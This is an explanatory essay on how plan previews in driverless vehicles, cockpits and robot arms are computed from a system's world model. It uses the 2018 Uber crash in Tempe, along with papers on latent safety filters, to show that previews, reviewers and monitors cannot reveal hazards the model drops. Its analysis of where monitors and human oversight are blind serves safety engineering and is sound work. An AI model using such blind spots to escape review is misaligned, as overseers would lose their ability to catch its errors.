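# Plan previews and the hazards a system's world model leaves out

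## What a plan preview is and how it is produced

A plan preview shows a person what an automated system plans to do and what it predicts will follow, before or while the system acts. Examples include passenger screens in driverless taxis, projected flight paths in cockpits and simulated motions of robot arms. The reviewer is the person who looks at the preview and may stop or change the plan. The system computes the preview from its world model, which is its internal representation of its surroundings and how they will change.

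Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling along a two-lane road in the evening with a safety attendant on board. The attendant's screen shows the lane in grey, two cars ahead as blue boxes, and the shuttle's planned path as a green ribbon. The ribbon runs straight ahead with nothing across it. In the real lane, a wooden kitchen chair that fell off a trailer is standing fifty metres ahead. The screen has correctly drawn every object on the list it received from the shuttle's software, but the list doesn't include the chair.

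### From sensor to screen

Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, is a convenient example of how that happens because its developers document the messages each part sends to the next. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0. That version also offers a learned planner, but the rule-based stack remains the default, according to *Architecture 2.0*.

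The chain begins with the sensors. Cameras supply images and radars supply rough object reports. Lidars measure distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and they supply a point cloud, which is a set of positions where the light bounced back. The chair's seat and thin legs return a handful of points. The software also receives a stored map and the vehicle's position and speed.

Before object recognition, a ground filter removes the points that belong to the road surface. The remaining obstacle points show where something is, but not what it is. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists grass, water splashes, smoke, vapour, newspapers and plastic bags as things this step should leave out. These exclusions are reasonable, since a vehicle that braked for every plastic bag would be dangerous, but they are also decisions about what counts as a hazard, which the developers made long before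 any reviewer looked at a screen.

Detection turns points into objects. The default detector, a neural network called CenterPoint, covers a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the vehicle on each side. It divides this space into cells 0.32 metres wide, so the seat of a chair is not much wider than one cell. The network scores each candidate object, and the software throws away those that score below 0.35. A second detector runs in parallel and groups neighbouring obstacle points into clusters. It needs no training on chairs, but one filter removes points that match the stored map before clustering, and another keeps only clusters that lie on mapped lanes.

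Classification assigns each object probabilities over a fixed set of labels. Autoware has twelve, including car, truck, pedestrian, animal, hazard and unknown. A chair has no label of its own, so the best available would be "hazard" or "unknown". According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the test system that Uber ran in 2018 used an object's class to guess where it was heading. The system generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane, but it gave no goal to an object of unknown class.

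Tracking then links the detections from successive moments, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker sends out results ten times a second. It can keep tracking an object that one detector briefly misses, and it deletes old tracks. Prediction then extends the tracks into the future along the map's lanes, producing several possible paths for an object, each with a confidence.

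The planner receives these objects and paths, along with the unlabelled obstacle points, the state of the traffic lights, and a grid that marks as unknown every cell the sensors cannot see. It outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. Autoware's *Planning* describes a further output, the "path candidate", which is the path that a planning module is about to take. The planner publishes it so that users can interrupt the manoeuvre. The chair could affect the plan as a recognised object or as obstacle points, so a green ribbon that runs straight through it suggests that both routes failed.

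The system draws the preview last, using the model's output rather than the camera's. Autoware's viewer has a plugin for this which, according to ROS Index's *autoware_perception_rviz_plugin*, takes lists of detected, tracked and predicted objects as input. It can draw a ready-made three-dimensional figure for each object according to its class. For cars, it picks a sedan or an SUV based on the ratio of height to length. The SUV on the screen is therefore an illustration of one entry in a list, and its sharpness doesn't indicate how well the sensors saw the real vehicle.

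The reviewer receives the finished picture and usually decides to do nothing. Many reviewers also have a raw sensor view, which is a camera image or other signal that the system has not yet interpreted, or the view through the windscreen. The attendant in the shuttle, for example, could look up and out through the windscreen.

Developers don't expect such a chain to be perfect. Autoware's design document, for example, lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal of its perception component and leaves it to those who build on the platform to reduce errors further.

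### Two kinds of world model

The world model in this chain is an engineered list. People decided in advance which facts an entry may hold, and Autoware's *Perception* describes them field by field: a probability that the object exists, probabilities for its class, its position, velocity and acceleration with a measure of uncertainty for each, a shape (box, cylinder or polygon), and predicted paths with confidences. A reviewer or an investigator can read such a list directly. The list can also record doubt about whether an object exists, such as an existence probability of 0.4, but only if the object has an entry. The chair has no entry, so it has no existence probability.

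The other kind of world model comes from training. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, give its standard form. An encoder E takes an observation o, such as a camera image, and compresses it into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises what the system has observed:

z = E(o)

A second learned function f predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action a:

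z′ ~ f(z, a)

The ~ sign means that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution. Applying f repeatedly, once for each action in a plan, produces a rollout, the sequence of future states that the model predicts. People can't recognize a hazard from the raw numbers in these states, so designers add a component to interpret them. A decoder can turn each predicted state into an image, and a classifier can score it as safe or unsafe. A safety filter can then use that score to accept each proposed action or replace it with a safe fallback.

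Engineered lists and learned models fail differently. With an engineered list, the designer has named the quantities that matter, so the system can at least track its uncertainty about them. Kim and colleagues call these known unknowns. A learned model gets its quantities from the training data. If the sensors that produced the data could not detect a quantity, the latent state may not represent it, and the system then tracks no uncertainty about it either, which makes it an unknown unknown. However, a learned model can also represent things that nobody thought to write a field for.

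Current systems mix learned and explicit representations. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a driving model that passes learned lists of numbers between its components and also produces explicit objects and road elements. Waymo includes the explicit structures partly because they let it validate the vehicle's decisions as it drives. The model's decoder uses the output of its encoders to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories. "World model" also has a narrower use. The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) generates artificial camera and lidar images for testing the driving software in simulation.

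### Previews in driving, flying and robotics

The passenger screen in Waymo's taxis shows the road, the crosswalks and a green path for the car's planned trajectory. It can also give the reason for a pause in a line of text, such as "yielding to pedestrians" (Waymo, 2019). Designers chose what the screen shows. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, then Waymo's head of user-experience research and design, recalls that an early version drew nearby traffic from the laser points. Only the sides of a vehicle that face the lidar return light, so the other cars looked half finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt the technology. They replaced the points with flat blue rectangles, but kept them for pedestrians and cyclists because riders liked to see arms and legs move. The rectangles are easier to read, but they hide how little of each vehicle the lidar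 detected.

An older example is synthetic vision, a cockpit picture of the outside world that a computer draws from a stored database and the aircraft's computed position, so fog and darkness don't affect it. In *Evaluating the Effects of Dimensionality in Advanced Avionic Display Concepts*, Alexander, Prinzel and colleagues tested several such displays in flight simulators. In their first experiment, pilots saw the commanded route as a tunnel of green boxes, with a marker for the aircraft's estimated position five seconds later. A separate navigation display showed a line that reached thirty seconds ahead. Much of the world model here is an earlier survey, so a tower that nobody entered in the database is missing from the picture even in perfect weather. In one unannounced trial, the researchers ran the tunnel through a tower that the display did not show.

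For robot arms, the preview is often a simulation of the planned motion. MoveIt, a widely used program for planning arm motions, checks each motion for collisions against the objects in a model called the planning scene. PickNik's *Interacting with the Planning Scene*, the manual for a commercial version, describes this scene as the "source of truth" about the robot's environment. In MoveIt's *Planning Around Objects*, a tutorial, the programmer defines a box in code, adds it to the scene, and watches the planned motion go around it. A perception system, if there is one, would add objects with the same sort of message. A MoveIt program can draw the planned path of the tool and wait until the user presses "next", and ROS-Industrial's *Motion Planning using RViz* shows how to move back and forth through the last plan with a slider. Pressing "Execute" then sends the motion to the robot. If there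 is a toolbox on the real bench but nobody has added it to the scene, the simulated arm can pass straight through the toolbox's location, and replaying the plan won't reveal the problem.

A learned world model can preview a plan as predicted camera frames. Kim and colleagues gave such a model three time steps of history and a series of actions for a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. They had it predict the next sixteen steps, then compared the predicted images of the pan being lifted with what the cameras recorded. Predicted frames are the most lifelike kind of preview, but they make it easy to forget that an ordinary colour image is a poor guide to the temperature of the wax, which was the danger in that task.

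### Four places where a hazard can be lost

The sensors may never register the hazard. A lidar gets no reflection from a child behind a parked van, and a colour image shows little trace of heat. Autoware's designers knew that hidden space would matter, so its grid marks hidden cells as unknown. This reduces the problem for blind spots, because the model at least includes which areas the sensors can't see.

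The world model may omit something the sensors registered. The chair returned laser points, but then a filter removed them or a score fell below 0.35. A missed hazard is a real danger that the world model does not contain, whether the sensors failed to detect it or later processing dropped it. A misrepresented hazard is in the model but has the wrong class, position or predicted path. In 2018, for example, Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, tracked a pedestrian but predicted the wrong path for her.

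The display may omit things that are in the world model. If the chair is recorded as a cluster of obstacle points but not in the object list, the shuttle may brake for it while a screen that draws only the list shows an empty lane. Designers also leave things out on purpose, as Waymo's designers did.

Finally, the reviewer may overlook something the display shows, as when the chair appears as a small grey box but the attendant is watching the mirror. This differs from an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not signal it. The attendant makes an omission error by trusting an empty screen and so never looking up at the chair in the road. Watching the screen more closely would not have prevented that error.

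The discussion that follows covers losses at the sensors and in the model, which need largely different remedies from losses on the display and in the reviewer's attention. A designer can fix an omission on the display by drawing more of the model, and can help an inattentive reviewer with a brighter colour or an alarm. Neither measure will show the chair if the model lacks it, because a preview computed from a model can contain no more about the scene than the model does. A source of information outside the model might help, either a raw sensor view or an independent check, meaning a test of the plan that uses a model or sensors whose errors differ from the planner's.

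An experiment in which people overlook a symbol on a screen measures attention, but it doesn't measure how often the symbol would have been missing. After an accident, investigators with good logs can tell an overlooked symbol from a missing one by looking for the object in the sensor recording, in the object list and on the screen, and then checking where the reviewer was looking. If the shuttle's lidar log contains the chair but its object list and obstacle points do not, the reviewer could not have found the chair by reading the screen more carefully.

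## Why a preview cannot show more than the model holds

Suppose the shuttle drives the same stretch of road on two evenings. The lane is empty on Monday, but the kitchen chair is standing in it on Tuesday. If the software drops the chair's laser points and everything else is the same, it draws the same green ribbon both times, so the attendant cannot tell from the screen whether the chair is there.

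### Two scenes, one latent state

Let x be the state of the world, including the chair if there is one. The sensors turn it into an observation y, and the encoder turns the observation into a latent state z:

y = g(x), z = E(y)

The argument covers engineered lists too, if E stands for the filters, detector and tracker together and z for everything they pass on. Let u be the plan. The display computes a preview p from the latent state and the plan:

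p = V(z, u)

The preview depends on the true state x only through z = g(x). If two states x and x′ give the same z, they give the same preview for any plan. A planner that works from z will also propose the same plan in both states, so the ribbon will match too.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for safety filters. They write Φ(x) = E(g(x)) for the whole route from world to latent state, and r(z, u) for the filter's decision to accept or refuse an action u. Their Proposition 3 has two parts:

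(a) If Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u) for every u.

(b) If g(x) = g(x′), then Φ(x) = Φ(x′).

(a) follows directly because r depends on x only through Φ(x). When u is safe in x but leads to a failure in x′, the filter still makes the same decision in both, so it either accepts the dangerous action in x′ or refuses the harmless one in x.

That proof does not require r to be a computer program or to have only two outputs. If V replaces r, part (a) becomes the claim that the two previews are identical. If a reviewer sees only the preview, the reviewer's decision depends on p, which depends on z and u. The display and the reviewer together are therefore another function of z and u, in effect a safety filter that includes a person. Better training or a larger screen may improve how that person uses z, but neither adds anything to z.

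People aren't perfectly consistent, so suppose the reviewer stops the shuttle nine times out of ten on seeing this preview. They will stop for nine in ten of the hidden chairs and for the same share of empty lanes that look identical in the preview. Random variation in a rollout doesn't help either, since it is unrelated to the chair.

Latent states made of continuous numbers are rarely identical. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that a neural encoder gives every logged example its own value. In practice, though, two nearly identical states are usually enough to hide a difference from a person viewing the preview. If the chair changes z only in the sixth decimal place, the picture will probably look the same to that person, although a classifier trained to find the difference might still detect it.

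The proposition still leaves room for caution, because whether two scenes with the same z need different decisions depends on the action. Continuing at 50 km/h is safe only if the lane is empty, whereas creeping forward behind a bumper that stops the shuttle on contact may be safe either way. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) measure how far true safety can fall among the states that share a latent state. They show that a filter can allow for that fall by adding a margin if the fall is finite, but the filter then refuses more plans.

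### Lost at the sensor or lost in the encoder

Part (b) of the proposition separates two kinds of loss. When a parked van hides the chair, the cameras and lidar record the same thing as they would without the chair, so g(x) = g(x′). Every encoder, however good, then gives the same latent state. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the term "blind region" for a whole area that a perception system fails to observe, as opposed to a single missed object. Retraining the software won't recover anything from such a region, but adding a sensor in another position or driving a few metres further might.

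The lidar did record the chair in the open lane, but the software then mapped two different observations to the same z. A second encoder reading the same observation could recover the chair, and so could a person looking at the camera image. A raw sensor view therefore bypasses E but not g. The view through the windscreen bypasses both, although human eyes are limited in the dark.

If the sensor log contains the hazard, the encoder lost it. If nobody can find the hazard in the log, the sensors may have missed it, but that is less certain because a better program might find it later.

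Many encoders take a short history of observations instead of a single one. The proposition still holds if x includes the recent past, but fewer pairs of scenes match, because a chair that the van hides now may have been in view two seconds ago.

### How much information survives

Most losses are partial. A model may register most chairs and drop a few, and for such cases information theory gives a more general result. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let H record whether the scene contains a hazard. When each stage is computed only from the one before it, the data-processing inequality holds:

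I(H; y) ≥ I(H; z) ≥ I(H; p)

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of university notes on information theory, gives a short proof. Count the information that y and z jointly carry about H in two different orders:

I(H; y, z) = I(H; z) + I(H; y | z) = I(H; y) + I(H; z | y)

The last term is zero, because anyone who already has y learns nothing more about H from z. The term I(H; y | z) can't be negative, so I(H; y) is at least as large as I(H; z). The same steps apply to z and p.

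The two sides are equal when I(H; y | z) = 0, which means that the encoder discarded only information with no bearing on the hazard. An encoder that discards the colour of the sky is lossy, but the loss matters for a preview only if the colour is relevant to the hazard.

Kim and colleagues estimated this quantity for the pan of wax. Features from the colour camera removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while features from an infrared camera removed 80%. These are lower bounds, because the researchers used a simple classifier and a better one might extract more. With the colour features, the classifier labelled 87% of moments correctly, but its accuracy drops to 63% when safe and unsafe moments count equally. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when the sensor provides little information about the rare unsafe moments.

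People find a drawn scene much more informative than a cloud of laser points. This is consistent with the inequality, because mutual information doesn't account for the effort of extracting an answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. For an observer with limited computing power, processing can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that such processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information. An attendant with one second to spare learns more from a blue box than from thousands of points, provided the model contains an object to draw the box around.

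### What a clear preview is worth

An empty preview is still evidence that the road is clear, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose that 1% of scenes contain a hazard, and that the model never raises a false alarm but misses 10% of hazards without glare and 80% with glare from a low sun. The counts for 10,000 scenes with glare and 10,000 without are as follows.

| | Normal light | Glare |
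|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a hazard | 100 | 100 |
| Hazards the preview shows | 90 | 20 |
| Hazards the model misses | 10 | 80 |
| Clear previews | 9,910 | 9,980 |
| Chance of a hazard when the preview is clear | 0.10% | 0.80% |

With p for the share of scenes that contain a hazard and m for the miss rate, the general formula is:

P(hazard | clear preview) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Before looking at the screen, the attendant should put the chance of a hazard at 1%. In normal light, a preview that shows no hazard lowers that chance to 0.1%. In glare, the same picture lowers it only to 0.8%, so the attendant learns very little. Measured by mutual information, the preview removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the hazard in normal light and about 17% in glare.

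The difference between glare and normal light is hard to see in an overall average. If glare affects 5% of scenes, the overall chance that a hazard is present when the preview shows none is about 0.14%, close to the figure for normal light. But nearly a third of the missed hazards occur in the scenes with glare.

The figures in the example are invented, but real miss rates also vary widely. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) compared colour cameras with short-wave infrared cameras on the same roads. Their colour-camera detector found 76% of objects in a test set that covered four kinds of weather, but only 33% in scenes with glare on the windshield. A matching detector found 72% in the infrared images of those glare scenes, so much of the loss happened at the colour sensor. The contrast is somewhat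 exaggerated, because the researchers chose glare scenes that showed an infrared advantage, and most of the objects in them were cars.

Darkness has a similar effect. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and found that the detectors' average precision fell by up to 62.9% at night. Average precision penalises both misses and false alarms, so the fall doesn't convert directly into a miss rate.

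A reviewer can't always guess which conditions a system handles badly. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the US road-safety institute's night tests of automatic braking. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, although such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The tests measured braking, not what a display would have shown, so a car may have detected the dummy without acting on it. Still, a reviewer who assumed that a person they could easily see was also easy for the car to see would have been badly wrong about two of the three cars.

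Developers don't know their miss rates exactly either, because they measure misses against labels drawn by people, who also overlook objects. If both the labeller and the detector overlook a pedestrian, the miss isn't counted. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked four widely used image collections, and its corrected labels cut the rate of missing objects by 50% to 72%.

It is tempting to add a second reviewer. If each of two reviewers independently missed 10% of hazards, only 1% would get past both, and the chance of a hazard behind a preview that both had approved would be about 0.01%. But here the model makes the miss, and it makes it once, before either person looks. Two reviewers who have only the preview can draw on nothing else, so their agreement leaves the chance where it was:

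P(hazard | clear preview, both approve) = P(hazard | clear preview)

The answer is still 0.1% in normal light and 0.8% in glare.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version for majority votes. In the classical theory of juries, a large enough jury of moderately competent people is almost certain to be right. This fails when all the jurors rely on the same evidence. As the jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because more jurors can correct misreadings of the evidence but not the evidence itself. The classical result applies when each juror brings separate information, for example by viewing the crime scene from a different position.

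A second attendant watching the preview can notice a small grey box that the first one overlooked, but would do more good looking out of the window for hazards that the model has missed.

### What a reviewer can still catch

Reviewers can catch phantom objects, which the model contains but the world does not. Strictly, the proposition applies to these too. If a puff of steam and a parked motorcycle produce the same entry in the list, the two previews match, and nobody can tell from the preview alone which one is there. But the preview shows where to check, so an attendant who sees a motorcycle drawn twenty metres ahead can look up at that spot and find steam. A chair missing from the model is not drawn anywhere, so the attendant would have to search the whole road to find it.

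People who check labelled images face the same asymmetry. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that catching a wrong class or a badly placed box only requires verifying an existing label, whereas finding a missing label requires reviewing the whole image. They rechecked the pedestrian labels in a well-known driving dataset and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic methods for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them.

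False alarms can also keep a reviewer busy without helping them find missed hazards. Suppose the model in the example, in normal light, raises a false alarm in 5% of the hazard-free scenes. The chance of a hazard behind a clear preview rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but there are now 585 warnings, 495 of them false. An attendant who looks up to check each warning will correct hundreds of errors but have no prompt to look for the ten missed hazards.

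The two errors also have different effects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores phantom objects by how much speed the vehicle loses needlessly, and missed objects by how hard it must eventually brake. By the paper's thresholds, between 65% and 93% of the errors in two driving datasets were not critical. Passengers can feel a needless slowdown and ask about it, but they may not notice a missed object until the vehicle brakes late.

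Bad goals and bad plans are easier to catch from a preview. The proposition holds the plan fixed and varies the world, so it still allows a preview to show how two plans differ. If the ribbon leads to the wrong address, or passes within a hand's width of a cyclist whom the screen shows correctly, the reviewer has enough information to object. An automatic filter can also catch such errors. In a maze experiment by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, a filter whose latent state no longer represented a movable block still cut wall collisions from 37% of episodes to 1%, though it also rejected many safe moves.

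A missed hazard sometimes leaves indirect traces. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash in which the Apollo driving software detected pedestrians only about 45% of the time in the last four seconds, and reliably only in the last half second. A reviewer watching an unsmoothed display would have seen figures blinking on and off, which is a good reason to stop. A tracker that fills short gaps in detection, as Autoware's can, makes the display steadier but may hide the blinking. The tests also included a deer that Apollo never detected before the collision, so even an unsmoothed display would not have shown it.

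Other traffic can also reveal a hazard. If the two cars ahead of the shuttle swerve around the chair, the screen shows them swerving, and an attendant may infer that something is in the lane. The latent states for the empty road and the blocked road now differ, so the proposition no longer applies to them. A missed hazard may also become apparent when the next observation contradicts the model's prediction, and some systems use measured prediction error as a warning.

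Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian show with a small example when such traces exist. Take a system with one visible quantity z and one hidden quantity w, where z changes at the rate

dz/dt = u + cw

Here u is the control input and c is the strength of the hidden quantity w's influence on the visible quantity z. If c is not zero, an observer can recover w from the motion, as w = (dz/dt − u)/c. If c is zero, z moves exactly as the model predicts, whatever w does. The researchers let w grow exponentially and define safety so that it falls as w rises. With c at zero and no control input, a run that starts at w = 0 stays safe forever, while one that starts slightly above zero becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Throughout both runs, the latent states are identical and the prediction error is zero. The researchers conclude that no monitor reading the history of latent states and actions can separate the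 two. Watching a preview for longer therefore helps a reviewer only if the hazard affects something the model represents.

The reviewer can still use what they know from elsewhere. The attendant may have noticed the low sun and recalled that the cameras work poorly in it, which justifies using the 0.8% figure instead of 0.1%. Or a radio bulletin may have reported furniture on this road. If the bulletin raises the chance of a hazard from 1% to 20% before the attendant looks at the screen, a clear preview lowers it to about 2.4% in normal light, but only to about 17% in glare. An attendant who has heard the bulletin and is driving into the sun should slow the shuttle down, even though the screen shows an empty lane.

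## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian who was tracked but given the wrong path

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

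The SUV's radar and lidar detected Herzberg seconds before the collision, although a common account of the crash is that the car never saw her. Footage from its forward-facing cameras gives that impression because she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. Fortune (2018) reported two months after the crash that the radar and lidar had picked her up about six seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), puts the first detection at 5.6 seconds, when she was about 107 metres from the SUV. The software then tracked her until the crash but misrepresented the hazard.

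### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was driving north at about 71 km/h (44 mph) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking east from the median, to the SUV's left. She had to cross the space where two left-turn lanes began, then the left through lane, and then the SUV's lane. The NTSB used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how the software's interpretation of her changed. The label "other" meant an object the software could not identify.

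| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | On the SUV's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
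| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Fully |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road. The sensors were working, and the system reported no faults during the trip.

### Why the predicted paths were wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the goal assigned to its class and from its tracking history, the record of where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that history and treated the object as new.

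This mattered because a single position says nothing about speed. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, x₁ and x₂, at two different times:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

After most reclassifications, the software had only one usable position for the object and predicted that it would stay there. If the object kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software began to rebuild its history, applied the goal, and predicted travel along the lane, although Herzberg was walking across it. For most of the approach, the prediction switched between standing still and moving parallel to the SUV, neither of which would have put her in the SUV's path.

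The system could have predicted Herzberg's path much better from the positions it discarded. She entered the left through lane about 3.9 seconds before impact and began to enter the SUV's lane at about 1.5 seconds. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres a second. If she had kept that pace since the first detection, a straight-line projection made at 3.9 seconds would have put her 1.7 × 3.9 ≈ 6.6 metres further to the right by the time the SUV arrived, across the whole left lane and 2.5 metres into the SUV's.

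The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", because it had no basis for predicting where an unidentified object would go. It treated the object's current location as fixed, and counted the object as an obstacle only if that location was directly on the SUV's path. This is reasonable for a rubbish bin beside the road, but as the NTSB describes the rule, it made no exception for an unidentified object that was moving.

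The consequences were worst 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg was now partly in the SUV's lane, so the software responded to her, but it had just reclassified her as "other" and therefore treated her as static. It planned to steer around her to the right, into the space she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the SUV's path and the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

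The software also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their observed velocity, but only if it detected them continuously and kept classifying them as pedestrians, which never happened with Herzberg. In one passage, the NTSB says the software did not classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, but elsewhere the NTSB describes the crosswalk rule as affecting goals and says that the software could identify pedestrians. The wrong class and the missing goal are probably best understood as separate failures, each of which made the other harder to recover from.

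Uber's staff knew that people cross roads this way. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the hazards that operators trained for, and several operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them during tests. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company relied on its operators to handle a hazard that its software was poorly equipped to predict.

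After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to treat crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. Uber told investigators that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing, and would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The test was Uber's own, but it shows that the sensors had recorded enough information to avoid the crash. It doesn't show how much each repair contributed, because Uber had made other changes too.

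### What a preview would have shown: a reconstruction

Suppose the SUV had shown a preview that drew each tracked object according to its class, with an arrow for its predicted path and a green ribbon for the SUV's own plan. Nobody saw such a preview that night, so the following description is a reconstruction from the NTSB's timeline.

At 5.6 seconds, a car would have appeared ahead and to the left, with no arrow. At 5.2 seconds it would have turned into a motionless plain box, and a second later it would have become a car again. At 3.9 seconds the car would have gained an arrow running up the left through lane, parallel to the ribbon. For about the next second, the preview would have switched between a moving car and a motionless box. Then a bicycle would have replaced both, standing still at first and moving up the left lane from 2.5 seconds, and the ribbon would have been clear the whole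 time.

At 1.5 seconds, the bicycle would have become a box at the edge of the SUV's lane, with the ribbon curving around it. This might have been the most reassuring picture, since it would have shown an obstacle and a plan for avoiding it. The preview would first have shown a bicycle in the SUV's lane with no clear way past at 1.2 seconds.

At any single moment, a reviewer could not have told from this preview that the path was wrong. A real cyclist riding north in the left lane could have produced the same picture at 2.5 seconds. A reviewer who watched continuously would have seen the symbol change between car, box and bicycle, a sign that the software was not classifying Herzberg consistently. They would also have seen the symbol drift sideways from the turn lanes into the left through lane while its arrows pointed straight ahead or disappeared. They might have remembered Herzberg's earlier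 positions, which the software had stopped using.

That drift would have been hard to notice, however. The reviewer would have had about three and a half seconds to spot it, trust it over the arrows and start braking. A display that smoothed out the changes of class would have hidden the best clue. But the software generated several possible paths for each object, and the NTSB's timeline gives only one at a time, so a preview that drew all of them might have looked less certain.

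The operator had no such preview. Uber had mounted a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. While the SUV was moving, the tablet displayed the route and the vehicle's progress along it, and the operator could use it to tag unusual events for engineers to examine later. It did not display Herzberg, her classification or her predicted path. The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring this interface just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction with it at that time, but it could not have warned her about the conflict even if she had been studying it closely.

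The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* includes a picture of the system's data about 1.3 seconds before impact. It marks distances ahead in yellow, the centres of the mapped lanes in orange, and the path the SUV travelled in purple. The picture is from a playback that investigators examined after the crash, though readers could easily mistake it for something the operator could have seen.

### One second without braking

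The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited its automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², a little over 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. It had also limited how quickly the deceleration could build up, to 5 m/s³. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, which was longer than the time left. Even with full braking from the first instant, the SUV would have needed about 27 metres to stop from its speed of 19.3 metres a second:

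d = v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m

Herzberg was roughly 22 metres away.

Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in any emergency that required more than these limits allowed. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began, so she could discover the emergency only by looking at the road.

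When the second ended, the system still could not avoid a collision within the limits. It was designed to respond by making a sound and slowing gradually, and not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The sound came 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph). Uber's system had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In most of Volvo's later simulations, that braking prevented the collision.

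If Uber's software had braked immediately, the SUV would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed, but it could not have stopped in time within the company's braking limits. The software had lost more time earlier, while it was predicting the wrong path for her and had no reason to brake. Uber later removed the suppression, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a crash less severe.

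### What the operator could have seen through the windscreen

An inward-facing camera showed that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone, for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact, slightly before the first radar detection, and lasted about five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

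The NTSB also considered what an attentive operator could have done. Drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lanes in a curve, so the operator might have overlooked Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, the SUV had left the curve and was about 74 metres from the point of impact, and she was walking into the left through lane, where a driver would normally be looking. If the operator had braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds, the SUV would have stopped before reaching her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

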